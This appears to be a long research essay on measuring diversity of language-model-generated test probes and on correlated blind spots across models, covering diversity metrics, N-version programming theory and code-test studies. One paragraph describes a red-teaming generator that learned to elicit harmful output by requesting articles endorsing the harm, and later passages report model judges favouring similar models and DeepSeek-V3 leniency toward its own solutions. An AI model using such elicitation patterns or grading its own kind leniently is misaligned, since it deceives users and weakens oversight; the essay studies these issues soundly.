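The order *q* controls how much common kinds dominate. At order 0 every kind counts equally, so the lopsided set scores 4. As *q* approaches 1 the formula gives exp(*H*), or 2.3, and at order 2 it gives 1.9. A low order makes more sense in a search for rare failures, where a single probe can be enough to find one. But at order 0 a garbled question counts as much as 70 good ones if the sorting program puts it in a group of its own.

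### The Vendi Score

The effective number requires somebody to sort the probes into kinds first. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score works directly from similarities. For *n* probes, the tester fills an *n* × *n* table *K* with the similarity of every pair, including a 1 for each probe compared with itself. The tester then divides the table by *n* and calculates its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These numbers summarize the table's structure. They add up to one and behave like the shares of underlying kinds, so they can go into the same formula:

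Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For the four date questions, with similarities of 0.9 within each paraphrase pair and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, and the Vendi Score is 2.44. The two large eigenvalues correspond to the two underlying questions, and the two small ones to the slight differences between paraphrases. If the paraphrases had a similarity of 1, the score would be exactly 2.

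The Vendi Score also separates the two sets of 1,000 probes that had the same mean distance. It is 2 for the set with 500 copies each of two probes, and about 63 for the set in which every pair of probes has a similarity of 0.5.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers, which brings back the choice of order. At order 0, however, the score counts every eigenvalue above zero, so the four date questions score 4 again, because even a paraphrase differs a little from the original.

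The similarity function affects the result more than the formula does. The tester chooses this function, and the same four questions can score anything from 1 to 4:

| What counts as similar | Similarity of paraphrases | Similarity of other pairs | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared two-word phrases | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Meaning, as in the example | 0.9 | 0 | 0.70 | 2.44 |
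| Same question or not | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Meaning, if all date questions score at least 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.83 |
| Same broad subject or not | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A tester who wants to find failures needs a similarity function that reflects failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that when several models are chosen to back one another up, their diversity should be defined by what it is meant to protect against. It found that similarity of meaning alone did not identify which models fail independently. The study compared models rather than probes, but the same problem arises when choosing a varied set of tests.

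### Varied prompts, one failure

Suppose the target treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A generator could write 100 probes about hospital schedules, train tickets, wages and birthdays that all depend on the length of February 1900 or February 2100. All 100 would expose the same fault, but they would score high on nearly every diversity measure based on the prompts, because their wording and subjects differ.

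*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) trained generators to elicit particular behaviors from a target model, using feedback from the target's replies. On a collection of harmful requests, the generator settled on asking for an article supporting the harmful behavior, with a few extra specifications. Each probe could concern a different harm, so an embedding that mainly reflects subject matter might rate the set as diverse even though every probe used the same approach. Training several generators on different examples produced different patterns, though some of them rarely succeeded on the full set of test cases.

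The success rate doesn't reveal this problem either. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a high rate may reflect many vulnerabilities or one that the method triggers repeatedly. It therefore also measures how much the target's unsafe responses differ from one another. This measures outcomes instead of prompts, but the scores, such as Self-BLEU and cosine distance, still compare texts. The leap-year fault might produce both the reply "yes, 1900 was a leap year" and a nurse's schedule with an extra day, which look unrelated as texts although they have the same cause.

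A more direct measure is the number of distinct failure patterns per probe. If 100 leap-year probes all succeed by exposing the same fault, the success rate is 100 percent, but the set yields 0.01 patterns per probe. Another set might succeed with 10 of 100 probes and reveal a different fault each time, which gives 0.10 patterns per probe. Studies of tests for computer code use similar counts of error patterns. The sets being compared should be the same size, because new patterns become harder to find as testing goes on.

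*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated system that finds failures and groups them into clusters. Target models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.864), which the paper takes as evidence that the number of clusters measures the diversity of failures. That may be right, but a clustering program can also find more groups simply because it has more failures to sort. Clustering the same number of failures from each target would help separate the two explanations.

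When testers have a list of known failure modes, they can compare which ones each set of tests triggers. The Jaccard index divides the number of failure modes that two sets both trigger by the number that at least one of them triggers. It is 1 if the sets trigger the same failure modes and 0 if they trigger none in common.

*LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) used this index on tests that language models wrote for two ordinary software systems. With a highly structured prompt, every model triggered the same failure modes, two in one system and seven in the other. The average overlap was 0.34 and 0.36 on the two systems when different models received the same prompt, but 0.16 and 0.19 when one model received different prompts. Changing the prompt therefore varied the failures more than changing the model did. This is one study, and its targets were not language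 models, but it compared the failures the tests found and not just how the tests looked.

Low overlap isn't always a good sign. One prompting method in that study had zero overlap on one system, partly because one of the three models triggered no failures.

Measuring the diversity of outcomes can't replace measuring the diversity of prompts. A probe that the target answers correctly adds nothing to a count of failures, but it is still evidence that the target can handle that kind of question. If a target has no faults, every set of probes has an outcome diversity of zero, whether it covers ten subjects or a thousand.

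### What to compare a score with

Suppose 500 probes about dates have an average cosine similarity of 0.75. Most of that similarity might come from the shared subject rather than from repetition, because any two questions about dates use similar words and have a similar style. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas.

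A tester can interpret the score by comparing it with the average similarity of probes that reviewers agree test different things and the average similarity of paraphrases. If these averages were 0.71 and 0.90, a set with an average of 0.75 would be about a fifth of the way from different ideas to paraphrases. The reference probes need to respond to the same request as the set and have about the same length, because probes on unrelated subjects would be much less similar to one another and would make almost any focused set look repetitive.

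Human-written probes are another useful comparison. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, GPT-4's news summaries were about as long as journalists', averaging 55 words against 52. GPT-4's were slightly more repetitive, shrinking by a factor of 2.36 under compression, compared with 2.28 for the journalists'. The 2.36 would mean very little without the journalists' figure. But a generator that matches human variety may still miss the Ethiopian calendar if the people who wrote the comparison probes also overlooked it.

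Overlap in failures also needs a baseline. If two sets of probes each trigger 30 of 100 known failure modes at random, they will share about 9. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) corrects for chance overlap in its score for programs that language models write. A score of 0 means that two programs fail on the same inputs as often as chance would predict, and a positive score means that they do so more often. Even the least correlated pair of models that the study singles out scored 0.80.

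### When the measuring model merges ideas

Embedding models and model judges learn from text, as generators do, and may fail to separate ideas that matter for testing. An embedding model might place questions about Ethiopian dates very close to questions about Islamic dates, since both concern calendars less common in English text. A tester who removes near-duplicates might then delete the only probe involving a thirteen-month year. A judge that does not know about the thirteenth month could make the same mistake when asked whether the Ethiopian question is new.

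This would make a shared blind spot harder to detect, because adding the missing kind of probe would barely change the diversity score. Su and colleagues found in experiments that the choice of embedding model can change which sets look diverse. Their results don't show that embedding models merge the same ideas that probe generators overlook, though this is a plausible inference.

Even random mistakes can distort a count of kinds. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels two different probes equivalent 10 percent of the time, and a program compares each new probe with one member of every existing group. With 20 groups, a probe of a new kind has an 88 percent chance of being wrongly matched to at least one group (1 − 0.9²⁰), if the mistakes are independent. The count then levels off even if the generator is still producing new kinds. This matters less for ten answers to one request, as in *NoveltyBench*,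 than for thousands of probes.

People can check some of these decisions, but Tevet and Berant found that raters struggled to judge sets of more than ten responses and tended to rate badly written sets as less diverse. Comparing a sample of pairs is easier. Testers can also give the measuring model pairs that they know expose different faults, such as the questions about 1900 and 2000, and see whether it counts them as different. This check covers only distinctions that someone already knows about.

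## Whether different models share the same gaps

If a test generator never writes about the Ethiopian calendar, a tester could add a second generator from another company. How much that helps depends on whether the second generator misses the same failures. Software engineers asked much the same question about human programmers in the 1980s, and their mathematics applies here too.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

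Some safety-critical systems run several versions of the same program, written by separate teams, and act on the majority's output. Engineers call this N-version programming. If each version failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted only versions that passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that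 had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight versions failed at once. If failures were independent, the chance of even one such input in the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000, even assuming that every version failed on 1 percent of inputs, which is more often than any of them did.

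Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary cases. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Their experiment covered only one program, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, also conclude that we can't assume separately written versions fail independently. They add that several versions should still be more reliable than one, although engineers disagree about how much more.

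### Why separate generators miss the same failures

Eckhardt and Lee had already developed a theory of such coincident errors in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985). It works for test writing too. Let *m*(*f*) be the chance that a generator drawn at random from those available misses the failure *f*, given a fixed number of probes. Two generators drawn separately both miss *f* with probability *m*(*f*)². Averaging over all the failures gives

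E[*m*²] = (E[*m*])² + Var(*m*)

where E stands for the average and Var(*m*), the variance, measures how much *m* differs from one failure to another. The term (E[*m*])² is what a tester would expect if misses were independent. The variance is never negative, so two generators miss at least that many failures together, and they miss more unless every failure is equally easy to find.

Suppose that generators miss half of the failures with a chance of 0.1 and the other half, which involve less familiar ideas, with a chance of 0.7. One generator then misses 40 percent on average. Independence would predict that two generators both miss 16 percent (0.4²), but they both miss 25 percent (the average of 0.1² and 0.7²). The difference of 9 percentage points is the variance. With more generators, the prediction gets worse:

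| Number of generators | Missed by all, if misses were independent | Missed by all, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.4% |

The generators in this example can miss the same failures without copying from one another, because some failures are hard for all of them. If no available model writes the right kind of probe for a failure, then *m*(*f*) is 1 and adding more of them will not reveal it.

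This also distorts estimates of how many failures are left to find. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by multiplying the numbers caught in two searches and dividing by the number caught in both. Suppose a tester does the same with a target that has 100 failures. Each generator in the example finds 60 on average, and both find the same 45, so the estimate is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together the generators have found 75 different failures, so the tester would conclude that 5 remain, when 25 actually do.

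The example assumes that half of the target's failures are easy and half are hard. If the target shares the generators' gaps, most of its failures will be hard, and a single generator could miss up to 70 percent of the target's failures instead of 40 percent.

### When a different generator does better

The formula assumes that a tester draws both generators from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions that teams write by deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages. If generators of type A miss a failure with chance *m*_A(*f*) and generators of type B with chance *m*_B(*f*), then the average chance that one of each type both miss it is

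E[*m*_A · *m*_B] = E[*m*_A] · E[*m*_B] + Cov(*m*_A, *m*_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two types tend to miss the same failures and negative if the failures that are hard for one are easy for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that two versions can do better than independence would predict when the covariance is negative.

Suppose, as before, that type A has a 0.1 chance of missing each failure in one half of the set and a 0.7 chance of missing each failure in the other half. If type B has the same chances on the same halves, 25 percent of failures get past both types. If type B has a 0.4 chance of missing any failure, 16 percent get past both. If type B has type A's chances with the halves swapped, only 7 percent do. Type B misses 40 percent of failures in all three cases, so a tester who looked only at its success rate could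 not tell the cases apart.

For questions about dates, a generator that works from a list of the world's calendars might cover cases that an ordinary generator tends to miss. A generator from another company might miss the same cases as the ordinary one if it learned from much the same text and gets the same instruction. The theory can't determine whether any two particular models share gaps. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) also points out that the theory describes averages over randomly drawn pairs. A particular pair may do better or worse than the average.

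### Models that choose the same wrong answer

One way to look for shared gaps is to compare many models' mistakes on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. In a Hugging Face collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs matched on 42 percent of these questions on average, compared with 13 percent if models picked wrong options at random. In Stanford's HELM collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the corresponding figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

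Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because a good multiple-choice question includes tempting wrong answers. People would probably exceed it too, so these figures don't show that models share more misconceptions than people do.

On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, and being from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rose to about 74 percent. On the Hugging Face collection, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5. A tester who replaces an older generator and target with better models from two different companies might therefore get a pair that shares more mistakes.

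Models from different companies can also have a connection that isn't apparent from the company names. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

They also simulated a job market, which shows how little a large panel of models can add. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with only 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random (0.75²⁰). Some of this is not error, because all the firms had the same job description and some applicants were presumably unsuitable for it. Some firms will also have drawn the same model. Still, the result resembles the table of generators above, where each added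 generator helps less than it would if the generators were independent.

### Similarity beyond chance

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

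κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the observed chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions, and *c*_exp is the chance for two models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes. If the accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and every question has *k* options, then

*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

For two models each right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, *c*_exp is 0.653. If they pick the same option 80 percent of the time, κ is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. Two models that make different mistakes on the same question count as disagreeing. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option, not just its first choice.

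Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind testers usually choose as generators. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

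Two separate teams, using different measures, found that better models make more similar mistakes. But part of the trend could come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong for 2 percent of the questions, excellent models will all be marked wrong on those questions for giving the right answer. These questions can account for at most 4 percent of the errors of a model that scores 50 percent, but up to 20 percent of the errors of a model that scores 90 percent. The models in both studies also date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since.

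Similarity between models also affects judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. With the marked model's accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Using a judge other than the target therefore solves only part of the problem if the two models make the same mistakes.

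### A correlation that random numbers could produce

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for shared errors in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated probabilities for 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its predicted probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

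That conclusion is too strong, because both errors contain the same outcome and so are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people wrote down random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions, and half of the events happened. The outcome would add a shared variance of 1/4 to their errors, and each person's numbers would add a separate variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors would be (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75.

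The models may well share errors, but a correlation of 0.77 between their forecasts can't show that they do, because forecasts much better than random numbers would correlate anyway. Spiro compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier work on other questions. Correlating the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be a better test, because the outcome would be constant within each group.

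### Models that write the same thing

The studies above compared models' answers to given questions. A probe generator has to write something new, so evidence about open-ended writing is more relevant. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests from real conversations, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had each of 25 models respond to each request 50 times. They used embeddings to measure how similar the responses were.

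Jiang and colleagues found that responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while randomly paired responses typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For each request, the 50 most similar of the 1,250 responses came from about eight different models on average. Some responses shared exact phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues call this an artificial hivemind, and warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

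Schaeffer and colleagues challenged this in September 2026. They had 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and they also reanalyzed responses from 43 of the models in the original project. Their main objection is that randomly paired responses have different subjects, so their similarity will be low whoever writes them. (The current version of the original paper also says that random pairs only show the scale and are not a matched baseline.)

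When Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the level that the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. In the original paper, 61 percent of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times as many, so the shared subject doesn't explain all of the similarity.

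The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. The 50 most similar responses would all come from one model if each model's responses were entirely unlike the others', and from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 writers who think differently.

Reading the responses is a simpler way to see how often models have the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of the 750 responses about time compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. Other comparisons included a sculptor (18.4 percent), a pickpocket (16.4 percent), a weaver (13.6 percent) and many rarer ones, such as a glacier, a calligrapher and a candle. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of the responses from the original project. The original paper had described two groups of responses, one about rivers and one about weavers,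 but the weaver group made up only 3.3 percent.

The reanalysis corrects the finding of two clusters but confirms that one idea dominates, even among models from different companies. Time may be an extreme case, since responses about it were among the least varied of the 12 topics. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Other evidence suggests that people would vary more. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

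The long tail of rare ideas matters most to a tester. If 15 generators each write one probe, most of the probes may be the same, but rarer ideas will start to appear if each writes thousands. A second generator is useful if its rare ideas differ from the first one's. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether every model has the same tail. Most of the tail came from five models that often answered with a list of metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a response that gave only one metaphor. A river appeared in 85 percent of the single-metaphor responses, and the effective number of comparisons among them was only 1.86.

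They also tried five more demanding prompts, including one that told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. With the strongest of these, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the responses that could be classified to about 35 percent, but more responses could not be classified. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Such prompts move models away from their most common idea, but it is less clear that they produce new ones.

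### Shared errors and shared omissions

None of these studies had models write tests. The multiple-choice and forecasting studies gave models existing questions, so their results show only how models answer. A probe generator first has to come up with the question, and it can fail to think of one that it could have answered.

Two generators can share a factual error without both leaving the topic out of their tests. Suppose both give the Ethiopian year twelve months. One may still write a question asking the target to convert an Ethiopian date, because the calendar's name appears often in its training data. Its answer key will be wrong, and a target with the same error will pass. But because the question exists, a person who checks it against a real calendar will find the failure.

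Conversely, two generators might answer every question about the thirteenth month correctly but never write one, which would leave the fault in the target hidden.

It is unclear whether shared omissions are more or less common than shared errors. Writing a question is often easier than answering it. For example, anyone can ask for the product of two twenty-digit numbers. This would make models better at raising a subject than at handling it, so shared omissions would be rarer than shared errors. But reward training can narrow what a model writes without removing the knowledge it has learned, which would make shared omissions more common.

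Shared errors and shared omissions probably have a common cause. If little of the training text mentions a topic such as the thirteenth month, models will tend to know less about it and mention it less often. A tester could reasonably treat a high rate of shared errors as a warning that the models may also leave out the same topics when they write tests. But the studies of multiple-choice questions are better evidence about answer keys and judges than about which probes a generator will write.

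Writing metaphors is closer to writing tests, because the model has to choose an idea. But a metaphor can't expose a failure, and the metaphor studies asked for each response separately, whereas a probe generator may see its earlier work and learn from the target's replies. The little direct evidence from test writing suggests partial overlap. When Lu and colleagues changed the generator, the tasks covered new areas, and different models that tested the same microservices shared about a third of the failure modes they triggered.

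### How to measure the overlap directly

An experiment could measure shared omissions the way Knight and Leveson measured shared faults. The researchers would need a list of perhaps 200 failures that users or human testers had already found in one target. No generator in the experiment should have helped to compile the list, because its own habits would then determine what counted as a miss. For each failure, people would also write and check a rule for deciding whether a probe exposes it.

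Several generators would then receive the same request and each write the same number of probes, say 2,000 per run, in five separate runs. The repeated runs are needed to tell whether a generator missed a failure by chance or consistently omits the probes that would expose it. A generator that exposes a failure in three of five runs can write the right probe but doesn't always do so. If none of a generator's 10,000 probes exposes the failure, a real omission is more likely.

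The most useful comparison would be between running a second generator and running the first one again. Suppose one run finds 120 of the 200 failures, and another run of the same generator adds 10 more. If a run of a different generator adds 35, the generators have different gaps. If it also adds 10, the second company's generator has helped only by supplying more samples. Researchers could also compare the share of failures that both generators miss with the share expected if their misses were independent. With 200 failures, the standard error of that share is about 3 percentage points, so they could distinguish the 25 percent in the earlier example from 16 percent.

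The researchers would next give each generator the probes it had failed to write, to see whether it makes the same mistakes as the target. Comparing these results across pairs of generators would show whether models that make the same mistakes also leave out the same probes. Having a group of people write tests from the same request would show how much overlap is normal for humans.

Even this experiment would probably underestimate the overlap, because the list can include only failures that somebody has noticed. People may also be slow to notice the failures that every generator misses.

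## When the same gap affects the test and the thing tested

Programming already has lists of failures compiled without a probe generator. Contest websites set problems, and people submit programs that are often wrong. Each problem also has a reference solution known to be correct. A submitted program is wrong if its output differs from the reference solution's on the same valid input, so no judge's opinion is needed.

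A test consists of an input and an expected output. If a program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, the input 1900 exposes the mistake, but only if the expected output is "not a leap year". A model that makes the same mistake might never test 1900, or it might test it with the wrong expected output, so that the faulty program passes. Researchers can separate these two problems by keeping the model's inputs and taking the expected outputs from a reference solution.

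### Wrong programs that pass

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, assembled TCGBench, a collection of 1,840 recent contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. They score a set of tests in two ways. For a wrong program *S* and tests with inputs *I*ᵢ and correct outputs *O*ᵢ,

detection rate = P(*S*(*I*ᵢ) ≠ *O*ᵢ for at least one *i*)

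The average of this over many wrong programs is the share that the tests catch. Verifier accuracy is stricter. A problem scores 1 if the tests catch every known wrong program and 0 if they miss any, and the reported figure is the average over problems.

Ma and colleagues had three open models, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen2.5, write 50 complete tests per problem. Many of the tests were invalid when checked against the reference solution. The valid tests often caught fewer than 60 percent of the wrong programs, and they caught every one on fewer than 10 percent of problems.

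Results improved when the reference solution supplied the outputs and the model only had to produce random inputs. On a subset of 270 recent problems, 50 such tests caught 81.1 percent of the wrong programs, but they caught every wrong program on only 16.7 percent of problems. That 16.7 percent is still higher than it would be if misses were independent. With about 41 wrong programs per problem, each having an 81 percent chance of being caught, the tests would then catch them all on fewer than one problem in 5,000. So the misses must be concentrated on certain problems, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory of coincident failures would predict when some failures are harder to find than others.

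People wrote the incorrect programs in TCGBench, so a low detection rate shows that the tests are incomplete, but not that the generator shares a gap with another model. Ma and colleagues argue for a shared gap using other evidence. When they plotted the error patterns of many programs in two dimensions, the models' errors clustered tightly while the human errors spread widely. They also found that tests built mainly from model-generated data missed far more human mistakes than model mistakes, and they conclude that such tests concentrate on the kinds of errors models make.

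This last finding is nearly the opposite of a shared blind spot, because a generator that tests for its own typical mistakes should be good at testing a similar model. But researchers can only count the model mistakes that some test has exposed, so the finding may overstate how well generated tests catch them. Model-generated tests do appear to miss many model mistakes. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with largely model-generated tests, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode, which found errors in 20 percent of the programs for medium problems and 40 percent of those for hard ones.

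### Models that take their own tests

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this more directly in *Coding Triangle* by having several models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, write both solutions and tests for 200 problems from the contest site AtCoder.

For each wrong solution, they recorded a 1 for every test it passed and a −1 for every test it failed, then calculated the cosine similarity between these lists. Most pairs of model solutions scored above 0.8, while human submissions were less alike. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it appears, because the score also counts tests that both programs pass. Two programs that each fail 5 percent of the tests, with no failures in common, disagree on 10 percent of them but still score 0.8. Counting only the tests that at least one of the two programs fails would avoid this problem.

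When a model wrote random test inputs and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs, the model's solutions passed up to 5 percentage points more often than on the official tests. The difference rose to as much as 40 points when the model also wrote the expected outputs. Some of this larger difference probably comes from expected outputs that repeat the solution's mistake. But a model that has to work out the expected output may also choose smaller, easier inputs, so the two figures don't cleanly separate the effect of wrong outputs from that of missing inputs.

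Several results in the same study are evidence against shared blind spots. The models' solutions failed some of the tests that the same models wrote, so a model can make a mistake in a solution and still know enough to catch it with a test. On easy problems, the model-written tests distinguished more kinds of wrong human submission than the official tests did, but on hard problems they distinguished fewer.

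DeepSeek-V3 also became better at judging its own solutions on the hardest problems. Zhang, Ma and colleagues interpret this as the model recognizing its own mistakes, which would be encouraging, but there is a simpler explanation.

 

A model that fails most hard problems would look like a good judge of its own solutions if it called nearly all of them wrong. That strategy would fail on easier problems, so a set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions would provide better evidence. DeepSeek-V3 was also more likely to accept its own solutions than those of QwQ-32B, which suggests some leniency toward its own work.

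### What human mistakes add

Ma and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps in model-written tests with knowledge from people. Their method, SAGA, gives a model ten correct human solutions to a problem, along with pairs of programs in which someone corrected their own wrong submission. The model identifies which special cases the correct programs handle and which inputs separate each wrong program from its correction. It then writes code that produces test inputs, and the reference solution supplies the outputs.

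The table compares sets of 50 tests on the 270 recent problems. The last column shows the number of distinct error patterns the tests reveal, divided by the number of tests.

| How the tests were made | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy | Distinct patterns per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and outputs (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% | 0.50 |
| Random inputs, reference outputs | 81.1% | 16.7% | 0.79 |
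| SAGA with correct solutions only | 88.0% | 26.1% | 0.96 |
| SAGA with corrected mistakes only | 88.2% | 26.7% | 0.94 |
| Full SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% | 0.94 |

SAGA appears to draw its human mistakes from the same collection used to score it, which would favor the versions that use those mistakes. The version with only correct solutions has less of this advantage but still beats random inputs by 7 points, so human knowledge seems to help even without examples of the mistakes to look for.

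In a separate experiment on problems from the contest site Codeforces, Ma and colleagues removed the human mistakes and doubled the number of correct solutions. Verifier accuracy fell from 47.1 to 38.7 percent. The tests were about as diverse as before, with nearly the same number of distinct patterns per test, but they covered fewer of the known failures.

An easier way to fill gaps is to combine tests from different models. On Codeforces problems, Ma and colleagues averaged verifier accuracy over sets of up to 50 random tests. Tests from DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.20, tests from Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.17, and a mixture of the two scored 0.26. If the mixed sets were no larger than the others, the gain came from differences between the models rather than from extra tests. This result is more encouraging for testers than most studies of correlated errors, but it covers only random inputs to programs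 and a few models.

### Whether more tests stop helping

Ma and colleagues argue that adding tests of the same kind can never bring the detection rate to 100 percent, because the tests overlap. Suppose that each test catches a wrong program with average probability *p* and that the results of any two tests have a correlation of ρ. The share of *n* tests that catch the program then has a variance of

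*p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

With *m* independent tests, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent tests that would have the same variance, known as the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Survey researchers use this formula when they interview people in groups, since neighbors tend to give similar answers. Ma and colleagues put it into the usual formula for independent tests:

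detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*_eff

As *n* grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/ρ, so the detection rate approaches a ceiling of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ). By this reasoning, if *p* is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, even a million correlated tests would catch no more than ten independent ones, and the ceiling is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

However, the ceiling doesn't follow from the correlation. The effective sample size reproduces the variance of an average, but a wrong program escapes only if *every* test misses it. Two sets of tests can have the same *p* and ρ and still differ greatly in how often all their tests miss a wrong program.

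When test inputs are drawn separately at random, each one catches or misses a given wrong program independently of the others. The results become correlated when researchers pool many programs, because some programs are easier to catch than others. Let θ be the chance that one random test catches a particular program. The average of θ across programs is *p*, and the correlation ρ is the variance of θ divided by *p*(1 − *p*).

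Suppose that θ varies smoothly from program to program, following a beta distribution with parameters 1.8 and 7.2. This gives *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, as before. The share of programs that escape all *n* tests is then

(7.2/9) · (8.2/10) · (9.2/11) · … with *n* factors

This beta-binomial model has no ceiling, since every program has some chance of being caught. Suppose instead that θ is 0.28 for 71.4 percent of the programs and zero for the rest. The average is again 0.2 and the correlation is again 0.1, but the tests will never catch more than 71.4 percent of the programs.

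| Number of tests | Independent tests | Effective-sample formula | Beta-binomial model | Some programs out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 78% | 69% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 99% | 71% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% | over 99.9% | 71% |

Correlation alone only slows the discovery of failures. Discovery reaches a true plateau only if there are failures the generator never reaches, and neither *p* nor ρ can show how many of those there are.

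Ma and colleagues call their derivation an approximation, and they report that the measured detection rate for random inputs does flatten below 100 percent. But a rate that was still rising very slowly would look much the same. On the 270 recent problems, going from 20 to 50 random tests reduced the share of missed programs from 22.2 to 18.9 percent. If every further 2.5-fold increase in tests reduced that share in the same proportion, 5,000 tests would still miss about 8 percent. A tester would need far more than 50 or 100 tests to tell a slow rise from a ceiling.

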